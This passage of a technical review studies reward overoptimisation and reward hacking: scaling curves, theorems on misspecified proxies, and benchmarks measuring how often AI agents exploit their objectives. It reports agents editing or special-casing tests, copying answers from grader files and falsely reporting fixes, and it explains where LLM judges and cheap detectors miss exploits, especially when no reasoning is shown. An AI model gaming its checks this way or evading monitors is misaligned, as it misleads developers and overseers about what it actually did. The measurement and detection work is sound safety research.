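With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β = 2, where the gain is 1. This peak corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 attempts by the usual formula. The gain would return to zero at d = 4, after about 24 million attempts.

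The position of the peak is very sensitive to the constants. Lowering β from 0.25 to 0.20 moves it from 147 attempts to about 1,400. The height is much less sensitive. A developer who stops at 147 attempts when the peak is at 1,400 gets a gain of 1.20 instead of 1.25, and one who continues to 1,400 when the peak is at 147 gets 0.94 instead of 1.

In the 2022 experiments, larger policies also gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at about the same KL divergence as those of smaller policies. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

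Later work has used stronger gold models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used one with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts and found the best gold score for each proxy. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

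√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. The measured peaks fitted √log M closely, although for the smallest proxy log M fitted about as well. Extra data therefore helps slowly: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

The theory also suggests an optimisation budget of K ≈ log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a typical prompt. With 300,000 comparisons, the budget is 12.6 nats (about 815,000 attempts) if p is 1, and 8.0 nats (about 8,200 attempts) if p is 0.01. Nobody knows p for a real task, so the formula is more useful for deciding how much to increase a budget as data is added than for setting the first one.

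Training on written marking criteria, or rubrics, produces the same kind of curve. In a medical task in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model's score on a separate, harder benchmark peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps, then declined while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a science task, the true score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps, while the proxy score again rose steadily.

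*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the same problem in models that control robots by turning images and instructions into movements. A second model scored each candidate action. As the number of candidates grew, selection increasingly favoured actions with overestimated scores. Sampling actions in a way that favoured higher scores, instead of always taking the top one, helped only modestly. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations.

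Ranking ordinary outputs correctly does little to stop results from getting worse as a proxy is optimised. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that results depend on how accurate the proxy is among the best outputs, so developers should focus most of their checking on those outputs.

### Can anyone locate the turning point in advance?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can find how far a proxy can be optimised before results get worse. Whether optimisation eventually does harm depends on the tail of the error distribution, where the error is the difference between the proxy and the goal. Developers can't know this tail because they can't write the goal as a formula. Maier and colleagues consider eventual harm a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy leaves many aspects of behaviour unconstrained and the error can grow along any of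 them. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

A developer who can't write down what makes a repair good can still know whether one is good by inspecting it. In the running example, the peak, at 17 attempts, depends on how often the agent produces each kind of plan. If the rate of proper fixes is known, and the developer inspects 300 attempts and finds 12 unintended successes, a 95% interval for the rate of unintended successes puts the peak between about 11 and 26 attempts. This rough estimate is good enough because the curve is smooth, and stopping at either end of that range would still give a proper fix with probability 0.23 or more, compared with 0.26 at the true peak.

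*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a more optimistic picture for methods such as best-of-n. As optimisation increases, results can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline immediately. Because the curve turns at most once, finding the best setting is a manageable search problem. The search has to go past the peak to find it. This does little harm when the developer can throw away the bad outputs, but an agent that deletes files or moves money may do damage during the search.

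The early-stopping rule avoided every decline without using the location of the peak. This doesn't fully refute Maier and colleagues, because the developer still needs an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and a true reward that nobody has written down. That limit also has to hold in situations the agent hasn't reached yet. For the Mirage reward in the last section, an angle estimated from random runs could have been far too small, in which case the rule would have let the agent continue.

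The claim is therefore strongest where training produces behaviour that no earlier sample contained, as when o3 found the correct answer inside the scoring program. It is weaker for best-of-n selection from a fixed model, where the developer can inspect the outputs before one is selected. The suggestion that severe harm is the default goes beyond the evidence. The reward models that researchers have examined look light-tailed, and most of the runs by Karwowski and colleagues showed no decline, although neither result covers general-purpose agents.

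Maier and colleagues propose stopping early enough to leave a safety margin. A developer who doesn't know where the peak is can't measure a margin back from it, so they have to set a limit measured forward from the starting policy, in nats, visit counts or training steps. They then raise the limit only after judging results at the current one. A small decline can easily go unnoticed, because detecting it takes many judged results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of good results from 50% to 45%, a developer needs about 1,560 judged results at each of the two settings.

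## Counting what a specification must rule out

A developer who can't tell how far a proxy can safely be optimised may try to improve the objective instead. Closing requirements do this, but they exclude only the unintended plans that somebody has listed. Several theoretical papers examine how much an objective would have to contain for even unlimited optimisation of it to be safe.

### Leaving a feature out

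Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world as a list of numbers, each measuring a feature that someone cares about. Their model makes five assumptions:

- More of any feature is better, other things being equal.
- Every feature uses up resources, and a state is possible only if its total cost is within a fixed budget.
- Each feature has a lowest possible value.
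- The proxy leaves out at least one feature and rises with each feature it includes.
- The agent keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a small example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). The true value of a state is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and the shared budget is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each extra unit of a feature uses twice as much of the budget as the one before, so the best state divides the budget equally, with x = y = 3.32 and a value of 6.64.

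Suppose the world starts at x = 3 and y = 3, with a value of 6, and an agent maximises x alone. It can first use the rest of the budget, which raises x to 3.58 and the value to 6.58. After that, it can raise x only by reducing y. It ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0, where the value is 4.25.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles on a final state, every feature omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on a feature the proxy includes, and get a higher score.

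Their main theorem identifies when this becomes arbitrarily bad, using a condition that Neth calls Compactness. The condition is that, for any level of value, the states that are within budget and worth at least that much form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction either breaks the budget or makes the result worse than that level. Compactness holds exactly when every incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. In the example, x can never exceed 4.32, however much y the agent gives up. The final value would be about −5.7 if y could fall to −10, and about −95.7 if y could fall to −100.

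### When an omission does harm

Neth accepts that omitted features end at their minimum but argues that Compactness is the wrong test of whether this matters. It is too weak because it can hold even when the agent does no harm. If the world starts at x = 2 and y = 2, for example, the same agent raises the value from 4 to 4.25, because y can't fall below 0. Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every measure of value that has a lower limit. Converting the values in the example to a scale from 0 to 1, without changing their order, makes Compactness fail, yet the agent makes the same bad trades.

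Neth proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance.** In every possible state with the highest true value, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance.** At least one omitted feature is above its minimum today, and any possible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today's.

An agent that fully optimises the proxy misses the best state if Minimal Balance holds, and leaves the world worse than before if Actual Balance holds.

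| | Start at x = 3, y = 3 | Start at x = 2, y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Holds | Holds |
| Minimal Balance | Holds | Holds |
| Actual Balance | Holds | Fails |
| Change in value after maximising x | −1.75 | +0.25 |
| Shortfall from the best state | 2.40 | 2.40 |

The shortfall is also the most that it would be worth paying to measure and maximise the true value instead.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the earlier theorem already drives omitted features to their minimum. But a reviewer can use it to check, for each thing the objective leaves out, whether any improvement in the measured features would make up for losing it completely. In a bug repair, such an improvement might make up for losing tidy variable names but not for losing customers' data.

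All these results hold only if the omitted features compete with the measured ones for resources. Deleting the project's licence file doesn't help a coding agent pass the tests, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it. Careful checking, however, competes for time with passing the tests if the agent has a time limit. The results also describe only where optimisation ends, and Neth points out that they don't show how soon the harm begins.

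Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first makes the agent hold every omitted feature constant, so that a suitably chosen proxy rises only when the true value does. The second revises the proxy as the world changes, using each feature's sensitivity, the value gained per unit of budget spent on it. At x = 4 and y = 2, for example, y is four times as sensitive as x. If the proxy always contains the most and least sensitive features, and the agent holds the rest constant, the process converges on the best state.

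Neth objects that this requires developers to measure every feature and its effect on the true value, in which case they would hardly need a proxy. Neth instead suggests stopping whenever the true value starts to fall and then looking for a better proxy. This only requires knowing whether the true value is rising or falling, though even that can be hard to tell when the damage appears late.

### Counting in bits

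A count of features treats a rough description of a feature the same as an exact one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures information instead. It studies rewards that depend only on outcomes, and uses the mutual information between a proxy and the true reward, which is the average number of bits by which knowing the proxy reduces uncertainty about the true reward. If eight true rewards are equally likely and the proxy narrows them to two, the mutual information is 2 bits. If a designer describes their preferences in a message of fixed length, the message needs at least as many bits as the resulting proxy contains about the true reward.

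The agent in the model knows its environment perfectly and follows the best policy for the proxy. Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines:

- The contemporary value is the best expected result of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward, such as a neural network before training.
- The primordial value is the best expected result of giving the fully informed agent a reward function chosen without any such information.

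They assume that the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is much higher. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold T somewhere between the two. To stay at or above T, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) · [T log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B))]

bits of information about the true reward. B is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that such an agent obtains. The expression in square brackets is a KL divergence. With T = 0.5 and B = 0.01, it comes to 2.33 bits.

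The attainability factor, 1/p, makes the bound large. Here p is the highest attainability of any outcome, and an outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible. If no outcome's attainability is above 0.001, the factor is at least 1,000.

| Highest attainability | Attainability factor | Least information needed |
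|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,330 bits, or about 290 bytes |
| One in a million | 1 million | About 290 kilobytes |
| One in a billion | 1 billion | About 290 megabytes |

The factor arises because the designer has to choose the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes will be possible. Naming one safe outcome is little use if it has only a 0.001 chance of being attainable. The designer needs something like a contingency plan with about 1,000 safe outcomes.

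Marklund and colleagues prove a simple case by sorting outcomes at random into 1/p groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest proxy score in that group, so the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in most groups. This requires a few bits of information per group, and because the rewards in different groups are unrelated, the total is the sum across groups.

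### How large is the bound in practice?

Marklund and colleagues consider the requirement prohibitive. In their coding example, an outcome is a full record of future prompts, data and logs. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of them.

That estimate mixes up the information needed to describe an outcome in full with the information needed to pick out a safe one, which can be far less. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about 10 bits are enough to identify one. When T is 0.5, making B ten times smaller adds only about 1.7 bits in the formula, and B would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion for the expression in brackets to reach a terabyte. B could conceivably be that small if an outcome is an arrangement of everything in the world, but that needs a separate argument. With more ordinary values of B, the bound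 is too large for a handwritten specification but small compared with the data used to train a language model.

The other weak point is the assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one reveals nothing about the others. Marklund and colleagues relax this by sorting outcomes into known categories, with every outcome in a given category having the same reward. The factor then depends on the chance of reaching some outcome in a category. They argue that the factor may stay just as large, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

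That is doubtful for many tasks. A vast number of different repairs fit the category "the program gives the right answer on every input", and a competent agent can nearly always reach at least one. The attainability of this category is therefore close to 1, and the factor has almost no effect. The remaining difficulty is in the word "known", because someone still has to write the category into the objective in a form that the agent can't satisfy with hard-coded outputs.

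### Why random behaviour is safe and weaker agents can help

In this model, harm comes from competence. An untrained robot that moves its joints at random will probably fall over and stay there, but a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward would rearrange the world to increase that reward, and few such arrangements would be good for people.

Marklund and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a coding agent at an electricity company. An agent acting at random would rarely get a change accepted. But a highly capable agent, rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests, might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still passed. This could cause a severe blackout.

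The model assumes that random behaviour is safe, and the theorem does not prove this. The assumption is plausible for an agent whose mistakes mostly achieve nothing, but less so for one that already controls dangerous machinery, where one random command could do great harm.

A second theorem shows how limiting an agent can help. The agent maximises λ times the proxy reward minus its KL divergence from the best uninformed policies, so a small λ keeps it close to harmless behaviour. As long as some of those policies are better than others, even a proxy with very little information can help the agent favour the better ones. For any positive limit on information, some proxy within that limit beats the contemporary value when paired with a suitable λ. The theorem does not give a way to find this λ, so the developer still has to estimate where further optimisation starts to do harm.

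### What counts as a catastrophe

The primordial value depends on a guess about what a supremely competent agent with an arbitrary goal would do. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, dropped it for this reason and introduced two other reference points. The baseline value, N, is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value, O, is the expected value of a course of events unrelated to people's preferences, drawn from the distribution that takes the shortest program to describe. A performance V is η-catastrophic if

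V ≤ ηO + (1 − η)N

In the paper's example, a person gradually moves across a 48-by-48 grid towards a desirable square. The baseline value is 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable starting position and 3.7 from the progress the person would then make. The orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves 6 makes things worse, but removes only 23% of the benefit. A result of 3.9 removes half of the benefit, so it is 0.5-catastrophic.

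Marklund and colleagues also discuss the building game *Minecraft*. If every block were random, the player's city would be gone, but the world would be very unlikely to contain anything the player especially hated. The orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline but well above what a malicious agent would achieve. However, the simplest distribution depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the ideal city had the shortest description, although they dismiss such cases as pathological.

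The information bound still holds under the new definition. The bound assumes that the rewards of all outcomes follow the same distribution and are unrelated to what is attainable. An agent with an arbitrary goal then gets the same expected reward as a simple, unrelated course of events. The new definition's main advantage is a scale that separates a poor result from a disaster. A developer can estimate the scale's starting point by asking what would happen without the agent.

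### Proxies that are right almost everywhere

Developers often trust a proxy because it agrees with their judgment in nearly every case they check. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, examine whether such agreement rules out catastrophe. They call a proxy catastrophic if ever stronger optimisation takes the true value to its minimum, whatever the starting distribution and optimisation method. Each of their three frameworks has its own proxy condition, the test a proxy must pass before deployment.

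| Framework | Proxy condition | When a catastrophic proxy can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Finite number of states | The proxy differs from the true value in at most a fraction β of states | If no state is perfect, when β allows a single error. If k states are perfect and the true value takes at least three levels, when β allows k + 1 errors |
| Continuous states | The chance that the two differ by more than α is below β | Always, however small α and β are |
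| States described by a bounded set of attributes | The proxy rises with every attribute that people value | When some efficient state has the lowest possible true value |

An efficient state is one where no attribute can rise without another falling.

A railway with two switches is a simple example of the finite case. Letting both trains go straight is worth 0.9 to the operators, turning one train is worth 0.7 or 0.4 depending on the train, and turning both causes a crash worth 0. A proxy that matches the first three values but assigns 1.0 to the crash is wrong in only one of the four states, yet an agent that maximises it will crash the trains.

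With 30 switches there are more than a billion settings. Excluding every catastrophic proxy then requires showing that the error rate is below one in a billion, which by the rule of three would take about three billion random checks with no errors. The task is much easier if 100 out of 1,000 states are perfect. A catastrophic proxy then has to underrate all 100 and overrate at least one bad state, so it makes at least 101 errors, and about 30 random checks with no errors make such an error rate unlikely. But those checks don't exclude a proxy that gives a bad state the same score as the perfect ones.

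In the continuous case, a catastrophic proxy can match the true value everywhere except for one very thin spike at the worst state, which random checks will nearly always miss.

In the attributes framework, the proxy includes every attribute, so it avoids the flaw that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied, but it can still weigh the attributes wrongly. Cross and colleagues prove that optimizing some proxy of this kind lowers the true value to a given level if and only if some efficient state has a true value at or below that level. The table uses the happiness and beauty example again to show what happens when a proxy includes both but gives x too much weight.

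| Weight on x relative to y | Final x | Final y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 19 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

A weight of 19 is as bad as leaving y out, but doubling the correct weight causes a loss of only 0.17. In this example, a rough weight for a feature is much better than none. The theorem shows that a terrible set of weights exists, but it does not establish how a moderately wrong set will perform.

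### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Adding something to an objective can also make it worse. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an agent that moves between three states:

1. In the common state, the reward is 0. If the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and reaches the instrumental state.
2. In the instrumental state, the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal state.
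3. In the terminal state, the reward is a large number M, and the agent then returns to the common state.

Let ε = 0.01 and M = 100. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step, which is the best the agent can do. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the instrumental state a reward of M/20, or 5. Under the proxy, the cycle earns 1.03 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. Any proxy reward above 0.99 for the instrumental state would have the same effect.

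The problem arises because the agent can rarely return to the state people want but can stay in the intermediate one indefinitely. A coding agent that earns points for every minute it spends investigating a bug is in a similar position. Potential shaping avoids this by rewarding the agent for making progress, not for staying in the same state.

The mistake is easy to make when a reward is learned from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. Common reward-learning methods assume that people choose by immediate reward alone. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps and also consider where each one leads, these methods can learn the long-term value of each state and treat it as the reward. In the three-state example, an agent trained on this learned reward again stays in the instrumental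 state. When people compare longer sequences of steps, the learned reward is a blend of the actual reward and the long-term value, which can still cause the failure.

The theorem about slight errors applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures elsewhere but leave a general result to later work.

### What a trained model already contains

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want before anyone gives it an objective. This could weaken the pessimistic results in two ways.

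Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but acknowledge that this does not make them likely. Training would not naturally produce a proxy with one spike at the worst possible state, and they cite evidence that machine learning favours simple functions. Estimating the chance of a catastrophic proxy would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training can produce. Simplicity alone does not determine that distribution, because changing the language that defines "simple" can make the probability of any particular function large or small.

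The other concerns information. The bound counts everything the proxy reveals about the true reward, whether it came from the designer's instructions or from training data. A short instruction such as "repair the bug properly" can therefore pick out a detailed concept the model has already learned. The state of the world is also informative. Marklund and colleagues note in their paper on catastrophic performance that people have shaped their surroundings to suit themselves and that evolution has fitted human needs to conditions on Earth. This is hard to reconcile with the bound's assumption that what is attainable is unrelated to what people want. If safe outcomes tend to lie close to the present state, designers may need to specify fewer of them.

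But a model's information about what people want helps only if the objective also contains it. o3 could tell that its exploit went against the user's intention, and used it anyway. If training rewards an agent only for passing tests, the proxy contains no more information about the developer's wishes than the tests do. A learned judge that reads the whole transcript can add information, but it also adds its own errors, such as rewarding means as if they were ends. We have to measure how much information about people's preferences such a judge contains and how much a given task needs, because the theorems can't settle either question.

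The bound also applies only to objectives the designer fixes in advance. Marklund and colleagues expect an agent could do better if it kept learning what people want, for example by asking about outcomes it was unsure of. The designer would then need to specify less at the start.

### What a model needs before it can bear on extinction

Some researchers use results like these to argue that misspecified AI could end humanity. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) state this claim as "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", which holds that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, but ask which models could test the usual argument for it. In that argument, an agent with a wrong goal dismantles its surroundings for resources and gets past any restrictions people place on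 it.

Their method is to find the parts of the argument that a model can't leave out. For example, if someone says a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, a model with a stationary Moon can't test the claim, however accurate it is in other ways. By the same reasoning, a model of extinction risk must meet these conditions:

- Its designers have at least tried to make it reasonably accurate.
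- Concepts such as "human" and "harm" are not basic elements of the model, since the difficulty of defining them is part of the argument.
- The agent can modify or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes represent human extinction.
- The agent has a way round restrictions. The model can provide one by including other agents that respond to it, letting it copy itself, making the restrictions part of the environment, or including effects that its designer doesn't know about.

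The formal models of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Marklund and colleagues, and Cross and colleagues don't meet all of these. Each assigns value directly to features, states or outcomes, so what people care about is already defined. None of the theorems includes a restriction that the agent has to get around. They can show that a wrong objective leads to bad results under stated assumptions, but not that those results would include extinction.

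Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model meeting every condition would be too complicated to analyse rigorously, while a direct experiment could require building the dangerous system itself. They allow that the question might be split into parts that simpler models can handle. The omitted-feature theorem could address one part, which is what happens when a wrong goal competes with human needs for limited resources. Studying whether an agent could escape the limits placed on it would require a different model.

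## Measuring how often AI agents exploit their objectives

The exploit rate is the fraction of observed runs in which an agent used unintended means. Measuring it requires running the agent and examining what it does, because theorems about a specification can't show how often a particular agent will exploit it.

In the running example, the exploit rate is 4%, far below the unintended share of 50%, which counts only runs that met the objective. Attempted exploits can also fail. Gui's models searched for leaked answers in an environment that had none, so counting only successful exploits would have given zero. Anyone who reports an exploit rate should therefore say whether it includes failed attempts.

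Evaluators can give the agent tasks that it can't pass honestly, or tasks that it can pass either honestly or through shortcuts. They can also collect runs of ordinary work and check them for exploits.

### Tasks with no honest route

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives agents coding tasks that they cannot pass while following the specification. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in large software projects, and LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. A language model altered the tests to contradict the written specification. A "one-off" change replaces one expected value with a wrong one, while a "conflicting" change keeps the correct test and adds another that expects a different result from the same input. The unintended actions then form a forcing set, so every pass counts as an exploit and nobody has to judge the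 agent's intentions.

To check the altered SWE-bench tasks, the researchers ran the project's real repair and an empty one against the new tests, and discarded the task if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones, leaving 349 tasks in each version. The 103 LiveCodeBench tasks in each version had no reference solutions, so they could not be checked this way. Even on SWE-bench, the check shows only that one good repair fails. Where a specification is loosely worded, another honest repair might pass the tests with a one-off change, so a few of the recorded exploits may be honest repairs.

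The eight models, which included GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, could read and edit the test files and submit up to ten times. They were instructed not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that treated a test as a special case.

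Small changes to the set-up had large effects.

| Change | Model and tasks | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, conflicting LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, conflicting SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| An option to stop and call for a person | GPT-5, conflicting SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| One submission instead of several | Average of all models, conflicting SWE-bench | 38% | 33% |

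The option to stop reduced exploits much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests cut successful exploits to almost zero, but it also lowered the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that drop. It prevented models from editing the tests but, as in the running example, left other exploits possible.

These figures estimate how often an agent uses unintended means when it has no honest way to pass. They don't apply to ordinary work, where most tasks can be completed honestly. Suppose 10% of a developer's repositories contain a contradictory test, and the agent exploits 54% of such cases. These cases add 5.4 percentage points to its overall exploit rate, if the contradictions resemble the planted ones. The agent's exploit rate in the other 90% of repositories remains unknown.

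### Tasks with an honest route and shortcuts

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that they could complete honestly. The agent uses a command line and Python to do one of four kinds of job: building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through logs, speeding up a program, or reconstructing records from scattered files. The shortcuts come from a layout common in public benchmarks, where the agent can read grading scripts and leftover metadata. Thaman planted no other weaknesses. The instructions don't mention monitoring or honesty.

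Each model attempted 40 task instances, plus 35 chains in which later steps depend on the output of earlier ones. A program applied fixed rules to the log of every run to detect six kinds of exploit, such as reading the grader's files, tampering with a measurement or fabricating an intermediate result. It scored correctness separately, so a run could be both correct and exploitative.

Every step also has a hard variant with more data, tighter limits and additional hidden checks. The available shortcuts stay the same.

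| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard variants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The zero rates for the two Claude models are uncertain, because their 95% intervals reach 1.3%. Either model's increase on the hard variants could also be chance, but the rate rose for all 13 models, which is unlikely to be chance. The typical honest solution took 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones, so the effort ratio favoured shortcuts more on the hard tasks. In one standard run, o3 copied a precomputed answer from a grader's file in two calls, while the honest route took about eight.

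Zhong and colleagues found the opposite, that models exploited the impossible tasks more often when the original versions were easy. The two results are compatible because an impossible task cannot be solved honestly, however easy the original was, and cheating in a complicated codebase takes some understanding of the code.

Thaman's best evidence on reinforcement learning comes from two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, which then learned mainly from worked examples, had an exploit rate of 0.6% (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight to reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The gap appeared in all four kinds of job. Thaman acknowledges that the comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning, because everything after the initial training differed. Training on worked examples, which R1-Zero did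 not get, may have made V3 less likely to exploit its objectives.

The exploit rate also rose with chain length, but unevenly. It was low for one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. Thaman attributes the jump to a hidden check. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks on data the agent can't see, so the agent can no longer verify its own work. If that is right, moving the hidden check to the third step would move the jump there too, and task length would matter less than whether the agent can check its answer.

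Thaman then hardened the environment by protecting the grading files, checking formats more strictly, verifying each step and restricting file access. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). The plain average of the 13 models' standard rates is 4.6%, so the hardening comparison evidently used a different mix of tasks. The fall covers only exploits that the rules can recognise, and Thaman expects diminishing returns from hardening as models find subtler ones.

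The benchmark estimates how often an agent takes a shortcut when it doesn't need one. This is closer to ordinary work than giving the agent an impossible task, but the rate still depends on which shortcuts are available and how hard the task is to complete as intended. The results for o3 show how much the setting matters.

| Setting | Exploit rate of o3 |
|---|---|
| One of METR's task collections | 0.7% |
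| Thaman, standard tasks | 11.8% |
| Zhong and colleagues, conflicting SWE-bench, with an option to stop | 12% |
| Thaman, hard variants | 19.6% |
| Zhong and colleagues, conflicting SWE-bench, no option to stop | 49% |
| Zhong and colleagues, conflicting LiveCodeBench, loose instructions | Over 85% |
| A single METR task | 100% |

### Judging ordinary runs afterwards

A developer can measure how often agents exploit their objectives in a particular kind of work by collecting runs of that work and having a person, or more often another model, read them. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) did this in *Incident-Arena* with 3,000 runs in which ten models repaired faults in live software systems. The researchers planted no shortcuts in the 20 tasks. Before the experiment, they had adversarial agents try to game each task so that they could fix the loopholes.

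GPT-6 Astra judged each run and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A run that scores 0.3 or more counts as an attempt. This covers questionable behaviour, such as looking for solution files, which mostly doesn't affect the result. A run that scores 0.85 or more counts as an exploit, meaning the agent aimed to pass the checks instead of making the repair. An exploit that passes the checks counts as successful.

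Three other models judged the runs too. All four scored 2,272 of them.

| Judge | Runs with any flag | Runs in the exploit tier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

As judges, Claude Opus 5 flags about one run in seven as suspicious and GPT-6 Astra flags two in three. Much of the disagreement is about how suspicious a run must be to count. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra put only 51% of runs in the same category, but the rank correlation between their scores was 0.85, so they largely agreed on which runs were more suspicious. Such a judge is useful for choosing which runs a person should read. The percentage it flags means little until somebody has measured its errors, and Fu and colleagues do not claim that any of the four judges is more accurate than the rest.

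Refusals left 696 of the 3,000 Claude Opus 5.5 runs unscored. If runs that resemble hacking trigger refusals more often than other runs, hacking will appear less common in the scored runs than in the full set.

Judges can also mistake an honest error for an exploit. In a separate stress test, a hidden process restored a fault about once a second, so no repair could last. The agent reported the fault as fixed in 11 of 17 runs. A judge who read only the reports might count 11 deceptions, but in the logs, every false report followed a check that passed before the fault returned.

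Reading thousands of runs with a large model is expensive. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* describes a detector that costs roughly a ten-thousandth as much per run and, with 14 million parameters, is small enough to train on a laptop. On 442 runs, the detector caught 91% of exploits and GPT-5.4 caught 71%, with thresholds set so that each wrongly flagged 5% of clean runs. The exploits came from agents that had been told to cheat, so both figures could be lower for agents that cheat unprompted.

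The detector relies heavily on what the agent writes about its own reasoning. On a larger test set, which included agents that had refused to cheat, it caught 83% of exploits when the reasoning was visible and 9% when it was removed. A version trained without the reasoning caught 23%. This is a serious weakness because an agent can exploit its objective without saying so. In Thaman's benchmark, 28% of the exploits by models with visible reasoning had no stated rationale.

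### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

A judge makes two kinds of error: it misses some exploits and wrongly flags some clean runs. Let e be the true exploit rate, c the share of exploits the judge catches, and w the share of clean runs it wrongly flags. The fraction of runs it flags is then, on average,

f = e·c + (1 − e)·w

Solving for e gives

e = (f − w) / (c − w)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect diagnostic tests. Suppose a judge flags 37 of 1,000 runs, catches 80% of exploits and wrongly flags 1% of clean runs. The estimated exploit rate is (0.037 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), or about 3.4%. That is about 34 exploits, of which the judge catches about 27 and misses about 7. The other 10 or so flagged runs are clean.

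The correction is small here only because the two errors nearly cancel. The same 37 flags can mean something quite different with another judge.

| Exploits caught | Clean runs wrongly flagged | Estimated exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 4.6% |
| 80% | 1% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 1% | 5.5% |
| 80% | 3% | 0.9% |
| 80% | 5% | Below zero |

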